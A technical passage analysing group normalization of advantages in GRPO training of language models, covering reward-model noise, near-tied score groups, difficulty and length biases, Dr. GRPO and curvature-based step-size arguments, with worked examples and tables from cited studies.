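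A high score on Ties doesn't make group normalization safe. Suppose a reward model gives right answers between 5.0 and 5.2 and wrong answers about 1. It passes both tests. But once the policy answers correctly every time, each group contains only scores between 5.0 and 5.2, and the division rescales those arbitrary differences to a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation among the right answers to one prompt, before any rescaling, is more useful here. These answers are equally good, so all of that spread is error, including any consistent preference for one color over another. The answers in Ties are very short, though, so a team training on long responses would have to write its own sets of equally good responses.

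Measuring a reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses checks how well it ranks complete responses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and varied the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from Pythia-2.8B itself. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. Multiplying all scores by a constant multiplies their variance by the square of that constant, so they put all the models' scores on one scale before comparing them.

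| Training prompts with pairs from the policy | Within-prompt score variance | Accuracy, pairs from the policy | Accuracy, pairs from other models | Implied signal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 23% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 13% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 7% |

The last column is a conversion of the accuracy on the policy's own pairs. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the two are linked by

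$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{signal share}}$$

A reward model that ranks 76% of benchmark pairs correctly can thus produce groups in which more than 90% of the score variance is error. This conversion from accuracy to error share is rough because it treats all prompts as alike, and larger reward models may do better. With human labels, it also overestimates the error share, because disagreements among labelers lower the measured accuracy. However, 400 labeled pairs are enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and unlike the other methods, this one includes errors that all copies of a reward model share.

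### Following the spread through training

The remaining measurement is the distribution of within-group standard deviations, since an average can hide many groups with narrow spreads behind a few with wide ones. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with variance across the buckets, but prompts with near-zero variance still produced substantial gradients that carried almost no useful signal.

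The distribution of group standard deviations shifts during training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on agents that operate phone screens, logged the share of groups with a standard deviation below 0.01. Such groups persisted throughout training, and their share tended to rise as the policy became consistently right or consistently wrong on some prompts. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) tracks the fraction of prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. Both measures suit coarse rewards. With a reward model, exact ties are rare, and the threshold has to come from the noise estimate because 0.01 may be far below one reward model's noise and above another's.

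*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the coefficient of variation of the rewards fell sharply on grade-school mathematics problems and leveled off after about 500 steps. This measure divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it falls when the average reward rises even if the spread stays the same. It is meaningless for reward model scores because their zero point is arbitrary, so the standard deviation itself is the better quantity to log.

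Fewer curves have been published for learned reward models. Weng and colleagues say that responses in a group grow closer in overall quality during training, so they reduced the weight of the overall grade to zero over 800 steps. They don't report measurements of this narrowing. The noise may grow at the same time, because *Helping or Herding?* found that disagreement between reward models tends to increase during alignment. A noise estimate from the starting policy therefore goes out of date, and both the spread and the noise need to be measured again on fresh responses.

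### From logged scores to a fraction

Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, and a copy with another seed gives them 2.3, 1.7, 2.1 and 1.5. The differences are −0.9, −0.5, −1.0 and −0.6, with an average of −0.75. Their squared deviations sum to 0.17. Dividing by 3 and then by 2 gives a noise variance of 0.028. One group is far too little to go on, so suppose that the average over 300 groups is 0.04, which makes $\tau$ equal to 0.2. Eight groups from the log then look like this:

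| Scores | Standard deviation | Near-tied at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 | 1.12 | no |
| 3.1, 2.9, 2.2, 1.4 | 0.67 | no |
| 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.25 | no |
| 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.18 | yes |
| −0.2, −0.3, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.07 | yes |
| 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 | 0.02 | yes |

Four of the eight groups are near-tied. The average variance over all eight is 0.24, six times the noise variance, so logging only the average would not have revealed them. The near-tied groups account for 3% of the squared differences in the raw scores, but half of the total squared advantage under group normalization.

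Noise of 0.2, like the 0.3 assumed earlier, would almost never produce a group as narrow as the last one. Estimating the noise separately for each kind of prompt would help to interpret such cases, as would checking whether the scores correlate with response length.

The threshold often misclassifies a single group. With four responses and normally distributed noise, a group of equally good responses falls below it 74% of the time, and a group in which half the score variance comes from real differences in quality does so 43% of the time. With 16 responses, these rates are 62% and 8%. The fraction of groups below the threshold is much steadier when measured over 300 groups, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and it can be compared between checkpoints as long as the group size stays the same. If the noise estimate comes from seeds alone, the true fraction is probably higher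 than the measured one.

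## Difficulty and length biases, from right-or-wrong rewards to reward model scores

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, even when the verifier makes no mistakes and no group is near-tied. The effect is easiest to calculate for 0/1 rewards, where the standard deviation depends only on how many responses are right. With reward model scores, the effect can be much larger and favors a different kind of prompt. GRPO also divides each response's loss by the response's length, which shifts the relative weight of short and long responses. A reward model that favors long responses can add to that shift.

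### What Dr. GRPO removes

Liu and colleagues proposed a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the response's length or the group's standard deviation, and called it Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They start from the goal of maximizing the average reward. The gradient of that goal is a sum over tokens, each weighted by the reward minus a baseline. Neither divisor appears in this sum, so dividing by either one changes what the training optimizes.

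Dr. GRPO therefore subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. It also divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens in a response, instead of by the response's own length. The value of the constant affects only the overall size of the gradient. In the March 2025 version of the paper, a formula in the appendix still divides the centered reward by the standard deviation, contrary to the conclusion in the text below it.

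With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is low when the policy nearly always gets a question right or nearly always gets it wrong. Dividing by it gives such questions more weight, which Liu and colleagues call a question-level difficulty bias. They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales all questions equally.

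To test the change, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with 0/1 rewards, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

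The paper reports these comparisons only as curves. Its headline result is a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the AIME 2024 competition after training with Dr. GRPO. That model's average over the five benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.4%, but the table has no GRPO run of the same model for comparison. The comparison runs removed both divisions at once, so they don't isolate the effect of either one. The shorter wrong answers are consistent with the argument about length, but the experiments give little evidence about the difficulty bias.

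### Extreme prompts gain weight but stay weaker

Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that the policy's response to a prompt is right. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

Two published claims about this quantity seem to conflict, but both are correct because they make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compare the weights with and without the division, and say that dividing gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares prompts with the division in place, and shows that a prompt still contributes most to the update when its responses split evenly between right and wrong.

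Both effects appear in the average absolute advantage. Without the division, a right response has an advantage of $1-p$ and occurs with probability $p$, and a wrong response has an advantage of $-p$ and occurs with probability $1-p$, so the average is $2p(1-p)$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes it to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Pass rate | Mean-only centering | Group normalization | Increase from the division |
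|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| 10% or 90% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 3.3 times |
| 5% or 95% | 0.095 | 0.44 | 4.6 times |
| 1% or 99% | 0.020 | 0.20 | 10.1 times |

Under both methods, the average absolute advantage shrinks as a prompt's pass rate moves away from 50%, but it shrinks more under mean-only centering. At a pass rate of 5%, it is 19% of its value at 50% under mean-only centering and 44% under group normalization.

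Bay and Yearick also derive an exact formula for a single group. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the group's contribution to the policy gradient is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\sigma$ is the within-group standard deviation, and $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the right and the wrong responses. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. With mean-only centering, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$.

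They conclude that the standard deviation is the size of the update, but this holds only if the difference between the two averages is equally large in every group. When one response in eight is right, $\bar h_{+}$ is an average over that single response, so it contains more of the random variation between responses. This makes the difference larger and offsets the smaller $\sigma$. The identity is therefore compatible with the squared advantages summing to $G$ in every mixed group. As a group becomes more lopsided, the systematic part of its update shrinks but the random part does not.

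Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same reweighting as a change of objective. Mean-only centering maximizes the average pass rate. With very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Under this objective, raising a prompt's pass rate from 5% to 10% counts 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. Both objectives reach their maximum when every answer is right, so they differ in which prompts the policy improves on first. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such transformation to the plain pass rate, though they expect the best choice to depend on the task.

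That slope grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero, but the effect is modest in small groups. At a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight are all wrong and add nothing to the gradient. In the remaining groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the centered rewards by at most 3.02. Averaged over all groups of eight, a prompt can gain at most 43% in weight relative to a balanced one.

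Bay and Yearick estimate the effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They measure the share of the total gradient that comes from problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90%. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

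The simulation used 6,000 prompts with pass rates drawn from Big-Math and replaced the language model with one trainable number per prompt. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from larger updates. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update at the same learning rate.

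### Why scores are worse than verdicts

Among groups of eight with 0/1 rewards that contain both right and wrong answers, the largest possible standard deviation is about 1.51 times the smallest. For any even group size $G$, this ratio is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, which gives 2.07 for groups of 16 and 4.03 for groups of 64.

Real-valued scores have no such limit. The divisor for the group with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 is 50 times the divisor for the group with scores from 0.47 to 0.53.

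A small spread also means something different for the two kinds of reward. With 0/1 rewards, the smallest nonzero spread in a group of eight comes from one right answer and seven wrong ones, or the reverse. If the verifier is accurate, the one response that stands out differs from the others in correctness, and the policy can learn from it. With reward model scores, the smallest spreads come from groups in which no response stands out. If the noise is equally strong on all prompts, these groups also have the smallest signal share.

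Li and colleagues derived the limit of 1.51 in their October 2026 study of recommender models. They compare dividing by each group's own standard deviation with batch-level scaling, which uses one standard deviation for the whole batch. Under batch-level scaling, a group's advantages stay proportional to the spread of its scores, so a group with nearly tied scores gets small advantages.

Their training results match the theory less closely. The model answers a request posted on Reddit with a list of 20 titles, and each position in the list gets its own reward. The 0/1 reward is 1 if anyone who replied to the request suggested the title, and the fractional reward is the share of those people who did. The study measures recall, the percentage of the suggested titles that appear in the model's list. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the model gained from dividing advantages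 by each group's standard deviation instead of the batch's.

| Reward | Requests and model size | Gain from per-group scaling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | Films, 2 billion parameters | +0.69 | 0.32 to 1.06 |
| 0/1 | Films, 4 billion | +0.09 | −0.27 to 0.42 |
| 0/1 | Films, 9 billion | −0.01 | −0.37 to 0.34 |
| 0/1 | Books, 2 billion | −0.43 | −0.95 to 0.09 |
| Fractional | Films, 2 billion | +0.58 | 0.19 to 0.98 |

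With the 0/1 reward, per-group scaling helped the smallest model on film requests and made no clear difference elsewhere. It also helped with the fractional reward, where the theory gives most reason to expect harm.

Other runs in the study had the opposite result. Li and colleagues trained the smallest model on rewards averaged over one, two, four or all of the people who had replied. With one fixed divisor for every group, recall on the validation set rose steadily from 23.52% to 24.86% as they averaged over more people. With per-group scaling, it rose from 24.00% with one person to 24.65% with four, then fell to 23.68% with all of them. Averaging over more people makes the possible steps in the reward smaller, and Li and colleagues suggest that per-group scaling enlarges those steps. This experiment drew requests with many replies more often. When they drew all requests equally often,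 the fractional reward did as well as the 0/1 reward. In the Llama run that diverged with the fractional reward, switching to batch-level scaling let recall keep improving past the point where the run had diverged.

The study shows that the worst case can occur but is not inevitable when training on a learned reward model. Its fractional rewards come directly from human suggestions, so different rewards always differ by at least a minimum amount, and they lack the systematic errors of a trained reward model. Experiments that remove the division by the standard deviation under learned rewards are better evidence for that setting.

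### What "difficulty" means without right answers

With 0/1 rewards, the pass rate determines both the average reward and its spread, so a small spread always means the prompt is easy or hard. With reward model scores, a low average doesn't mean a prompt is hard, because a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can add a different constant to each prompt's scores. A small spread doesn't mean the prompt is hard either. The policy may write nearly the same response every time, the prompt may have many equally good answers, or the reward model may be unable to distinguish good responses from bad ones on that kind of prompt.

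Group normalization gives a prompt more weight in all of these cases. For reward model scores, the difficulty bias is therefore a bias toward prompts whose scores lie close together, some of which may be neither easy nor hard.

The interpretation as a change of objective also fails with reward model scores. The arcsine formula exists because the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is a function of the pass rate. With reward model scores, the expected update in very large groups is the average score's gradient divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation can change while the average stays the same, so in general no objective has this update as its gradient. Mean-only centering still optimizes the average score.

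Difficulty can also mean that some users' preferences are harder to satisfy. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, give the example of users who want concise replies, which tend to earn high rewards, and users who want technical, specialized ones, which tend to earn low rewards. Their method sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and normalizes each reward with the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the cluster's past rewards. If a group has mean $\mu_G$, standard deviation $\sigma_G$ and ordinary GRPO advantages $A_i$, the new advantages are

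$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_c}\,A_i + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The ratio $\sigma_G/\sigma_c$ undoes the division by the group's own standard deviation. If a group has a standard deviation of 0.022 and its cluster has one of 1, the differences between the group's advantages are 2.2% as large as they would be under GRPO.

The added term raises or lowers all responses in the group by the same amount. It makes sense for the rewards in these experiments, which measure exact matches with a known answer or similarity to a reference text. With a reward model trained on pairs, it would bring back the arbitrary constant that subtracting the group mean removes. On a task where the model picks a user's next film from four candidates, the method reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. The method changes both the baseline and the divisor, so this gain does not measure the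 effect of the divisor alone.

### How dividing by length changes the penalty

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so every token has the weight $A_i/|y_i|$. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore lowers the probability of each token in the long response only a tenth as strongly.

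If both responses are right and have an advantage of +1, the same division gives each token of the short one ten times as much reinforcement. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors shorter right responses and longer wrong ones.

These two tendencies do not necessarily change the average response length. If length is unrelated to correctness and the policy can only make all its responses longer or shorter together, the tendencies cancel on average, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Wrong responses grow longer only if the policy adjusts their length separately, for example by continuing to write when a solution is not working out.

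The training curves from Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this, since wrong answers were longer under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO. A length gap between right and wrong answers within a single model is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right answers 4,965. They suggest that hard questions call for longer reasoning and produce more wrong answers, which would create such a gap without any length bias.

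Turning off the division by the standard deviation doesn't necessarily turn off the division by length. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect the practice came from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length, so the division doesn't change their relative weights.

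### When the reward model also prefers length

A reward model's preference for long responses can combine with the length bias in near-tied groups. For example, the earlier reward model, which adds 0.02 for every extra 100 tokens, might score four equally good responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. The table compares each token's weight, in thousandths, when the loss divides by a constant 250, the average length, and when it divides by the response's own length.

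| Length | Advantage after group normalization | Token weight, constant divisor | Token weight, own length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.34 | −5.4 | −13.4 |
| 200 | −0.45 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| 300 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 1.34 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Dividing by each response's length weakens the reinforcement of the longest response but multiplies the penalty on the shortest by 2.5. To estimate the net effect, suppose that training can change only the probability that the policy stops after each token, and that this probability is now 1 in 250. The update from this group then pushes the probability down 1.5 times as strongly as it would with the constant divisor, so responses grow longer faster.

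Random noise has no such effect because it favors short and long responses equally often. By the same calculation, an equally strong bias toward short responses would create a push toward brevity that is also 1.5 times as strong.

This combined effect is an inference from the formulas. Liu and colleagues measured response length only under 0/1 rewards based on the final answer, and they did not remove the two divisions separately. The example also assumes that the scores differ only because of length and that the reward model's preference for length is exactly linear, which makes the push as consistent as possible.

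In the example, dividing by the standard deviation has a far larger effect than dividing by length. The group's standard deviation is 0.022, so group normalization makes the push toward longer responses about 45 times as strong as mean-only centering would. Replacing the response's own length with a constant would remove only the factor of 1.5.

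## What the division is good for

The simplest argument for the division is that it keeps the advantages from depending on the units of the reward model's scores. If we only subtracted the mean, tripling the scores would triple every advantage. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, cancels most of this change because it rescales the whole gradient, but it doesn't restore the balance between the advantages and the KL penalty, which doesn't grow with the scores. A KL weight of 0.04 would have to rise to 0.12 to restore that balance, whereas with the division it can stay at 0.04.

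Within a single run, however, the division makes this balance vary from prompt to prompt. For one prompt, group normalization with a KL weight of $\beta$ pushes the policy in the same direction as mean-only centering with a weight of $\beta$ times the group's standard deviation. A weight of 0.04 is therefore equivalent to 0.045 for the group with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, but to 0.0009 for the group with scores from 0.47 to 0.53. The less a prompt's scores differ, the weaker the division makes the penalty relative to the scores.

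The division also helps when one run mixes rewards on different scales. Suppose a reward model scores half the prompts with a typical within-group standard deviation of 2, and a grader scores the other half between 0 and 1 with a typical standard deviation of 0.25. With mean-only centering, the squared advantages on the first half are typically 64 times as large, so the second half has little influence on the update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both halves the same total squared advantage. A single reward model can cause the same problem if its scores vary more on one kind of prompt for reasons unrelated to quality.

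Both benefits require a common scale for each source of scores, but not a separate divisor for each group. A team can estimate that scale from thousands of responses. The case for dividing each group by its own standard deviation depends on whether prompts whose scores vary little deserve more weight.

### Low variance and slow learning

Small score differences sometimes reflect real differences in quality. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ in quality by a standard deviation of 0.1 and the score noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02. About 96% of the score variance is then real. But if advantages are only centered on the mean, this prompt gets about 1% of the squared advantage of a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the policy barely learns from it, even though it could.

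Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this problem. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$, they showed that

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_x^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the response length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to its weights, and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. As $\sigma_x$ approaches zero, so does the gradient, even if the expected reward is far from its maximum. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves the low-variance prompts with the same negligible share. A higher learning rate fails for the same reason. Only a factor that differs between prompts changes their shares, and group normalization provides one.

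The experiments in that paper don't test this remedy, and it could not fix the kind of low variance they involve. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the untuned model often continued the input text instead of answering, so nearly all its responses received the same low reward. Reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness all lowered it, while a first phase of supervised training on example answers raised it to 0.54.

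If one response in 10,000 answers the question, about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains an answer. In the other groups, all the responses get the same reward, so their advantages are zero with or without the division. A learned reward model would give these equally bad responses slightly different scores, and the division would enlarge those differences. The supervised phase worked because it made good responses common enough to sample.

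A later experiment in Razin and colleagues' study of reward models as teachers is more favorable to the division. They took the reward model that stood in for human judgment and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but its within-prompt variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five imperfect reward models they trained. The policy's true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate reward models.

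Across all the reward models in this experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If compression keeps the responses in the right order and shrinks all the gaps on a prompt by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation restores the gaps exactly, as its supporters hope.

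However, a team can't tell from a group's narrow spread of scores whether the reward model has compressed real differences or detected none. Razin and colleagues also trained with RM-Gemma-2B, an inaccurate public reward model that gave the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward. Their work therefore supports the claim that low variance slows learning under mean-only centering, but it supports dividing by the standard deviation only where the small score differences are mostly correct.

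### Real differences that matter little

Even a correct difference in scores may not deserve full weight. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A program gave each response 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. They left out the division in the main runs and restored it in a separate comparison.

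| Model | Average accuracy without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Early in training, the smaller model rarely solved a puzzle, so most groups contained only rewards of 0 and 0.1. Suppose one of four responses has the right format and none is correct. The well-formatted response gets an advantage of 1.73, the same advantage a correct answer would get if the other three responses scored 0. Subtracting only the mean would make these advantages 0.075 and 0.75.

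Park and colleagues traced the damage to the negative advantages. With the division, responses grew longer and the reward stalled after the model had learned the format. The same happened when they kept only the negative advantages, but a run with only the positive ones behaved like training without the division. They argue that large negative updates lower the probability of every token in a response, including the one that ends it, so the model keeps writing after it has given its answer. They saw the same growth in length with a Llama model.

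The 25-point drop is far larger than the usual spread between seeds, which was 2 or 3 points in the main four-number results, but the 3B model's 2-point gain is about the size of that spread. The smaller model also tends to settle for the format reward, so the result may not apply to a policy that starts out competent. The rewards in this experiment contain no noise, so the format difference was real, but giving it as much weight as a solved puzzle still made performance worse.

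### A step size for each prompt

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to divide each group's advantages by that group's own standard deviation. The reason is based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. A long step overshoots where the curvature is high but is safe where it is low, so a standard choice of step size is one divided by the curvature.

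With 0/1 rewards, the objective for a prompt is its pass rate $p$. As the policy comes to favor the right answer, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. The reward variance $p(1-p)$ is also small at both ends. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most

$$4X^2\,p(1-p)$$

where $X$ is a limit on the size of the features from which the policy computes its probabilities. Since the weights move during a step, the curvature nearby matters too. Within a distance of $\sigma/X$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the reward's standard deviation, it is at most $2.5X^2\sigma$. A step size proportional to $1/\sigma$ is therefore safe, and group normalization provides it.

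Their theorem compares mean-only centering at a step size of $1/X^2$ with group normalization at $0.4/(X^2\sigma)$. The step under group normalization is 0.8 times as long as under mean-only centering for a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, and 4 times as long for a prompt with a pass rate of 1%. The two steps are equal at pass rates of 20% and 80%, where $\sigma$ is 0.4. Group normalization has the better convergence guarantee when the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps. This advantage comes from the extra weight it gives to easy and hard prompts, which Liu and colleagues call a bias.

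The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Every reward is 0 or 1, and each prompt has exactly one right response.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that it turns linear functions of its weights into probabilities.
- Each update uses the exact gradient and exact standard deviation for one prompt, with no sampling error.
- Different prompts depend on separate directions in the space of weights, so an update on one prompt leaves the others unchanged.

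The guarantee concerns how soon the gradient becomes small, and the gradient can be small at a policy that isn't the best. The guarantee also compares two upper limits, and a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that a particular run is faster. The variance only sets an upper limit on the curvature. If a prompt has just two possible responses, for example, the curvature is exactly zero at a pass rate of 50%, where the variance is largest. Ge and colleagues found, in a language model, a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and an approximate measure of curvature at the same point in training.

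They also found that the gradients of different prompts, nearly independent at first, overlapped more as training went on, so they proposed a variant that doesn't assume separate directions. It samples each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so on average the variant gives prompts the same relative weights as mean-only centering. The variant's theorem is a good argument for choosing informative prompts more often, but it doesn't justify the weights of ordinary group normalization.

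### Results on mathematics problems

To test the theory, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with groups of eight and 0/1 rewards. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, grade-school problems that they divided into easy and hard, and the 7-billion-parameter model on 256 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on those same 256 problems. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

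| Scaling | 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only centering | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |
| Batch-level scaling | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| Group normalization | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |

At 1.5B, group normalization did best on all three tests, even though every method used the learning rate that suited mean-only centering. The methods performed equally for the first 100 steps. On the hard problems, group normalization then led mean-only centering by about 7 points, and the gap later narrowed to 3. Ge and colleagues explain that the division can matter only after the pass rates of the unsolved prompts have spread out.

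At 7B, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. The model could already solve 68% of the problems before training, which left few prompts to learn from, and those had similar pass rates. In another 7B experiment on harder problems, group normalization finished about 6 points ahead of mean-only centering on a set of competition questions, but each method had only one run.

The gains at 1.5B seem to contradict the Countdown result for a model of the same size. Different rewards may explain this, though the tasks and training setups also differ. With Countdown's rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 in groups of four, the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of more than 11. With 0/1 rewards in groups of eight, the limit is about 1.5. If the rewards are the reason, the Countdown result is the more relevant warning for reward model scores, whose spread can vary even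 more.

### The curvature argument with noisy scores

Ge and colleagues leave training on human feedback to future work, but part of their argument does extend to real-valued scores. For a log-linear policy, the curvature of a prompt's expected score $J$ is

$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - J)\,(\varphi - \bar\varphi)(\varphi - \bar\varphi)^{\top}\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the feature vector of a response and $\bar\varphi$ its average. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are exact, dividing by their standard deviation is again a sensible way to set the step size.

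When scores contain random noise, their standard deviation no longer tracks the limit on the curvature. The noise averages out of the expected score, so the limit depends only on $s$, the standard deviation of true quality. The divisor is the observed standard deviation, $\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$, which never falls below $\tau$, the standard deviation of the noise. With $\tau = 0.3$, reducing $s$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the curvature limit tenfold but the divisor only from 0.316 to 0.300.

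On its own, this would make the steps too short. But noise also makes the gradient inexact, and then a long step carries the weights further in a random direction. If $g$ is the expected gradient, $\nu$ the variance of its error and $L$ the curvature, the step size with the best guaranteed average gain is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{g^2}{g^2+\nu}$$

For a rough comparison, suppose that $g$ and $L$ both equal $s$, ignoring constants, and that averaging over a group of eight reduces the noise variance to $\nu = \tau^2/8$. Mean-only centering then corresponds to a step size of 1 in every row of the table.

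| True spread $s$ | Best step, exact scores | Best step, noise of 0.3 | Group normalization, noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 | 3.3 |

The argument holds even with a fair amount of noise. With a spread of 0.1, as on the earlier prompt B, only 10% of the score variance is real, and group normalization is still closer to the best step than mean-only centering. The argument fails when the real differences are close to zero, because the best step then shrinks toward zero while group normalization's steps remain more than three times as long as those of mean-only centering.

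The calculation also keeps the theorem's assumption that prompts don't affect one another, so the noise on prompt B harms only prompt B. Suppose instead that all prompts update the weights along the same direction. With equal noise, weighting each prompt in proportion to $s$ gives the best signal-to-noise ratio, so prompt B should count a tenth as much as prompt A, whose spread is 1. Mean-only centering counts them equally, and group normalization gives prompt B 3.3 times the weight of prompt A. Real models lie between these two cases, and the growing overlap that Ge and colleagues measured moves them toward the one where prompts share a direction.

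The curvature argument applies better to systematic error than to random noise, but in that case the division only helps the policy learn the error. The earlier reward model's fixed preference for length, for example, is part of the expected score, so the observed spread does limit the curvature of the objective being optimized. When responses to a prompt differ only in length, the division sets an efficient step size for learning to write longer responses.

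## Subtracting the mean only

The simplest alternative to group normalization is to leave out the division. Mean-only centering gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

and changes nothing else in GRPO. RLOO, the method Razin and colleagues used in their study of reward models as teachers, gives the same advantages multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, or 1.14 for groups of eight, so results for RLOO largely carry over to mean-only centering.

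When only the mean is subtracted, a group's squared advantages sum to $G$ times its score variance, so groups with nearly tied scores have little effect on the update. But dividing by the standard deviation also fixed the overall size of the advantages, kept them in proportion to the KL penalty, and limited the effect of any single score. Without the division, all three depend on the units of the reward model's scores.

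### What the units now control

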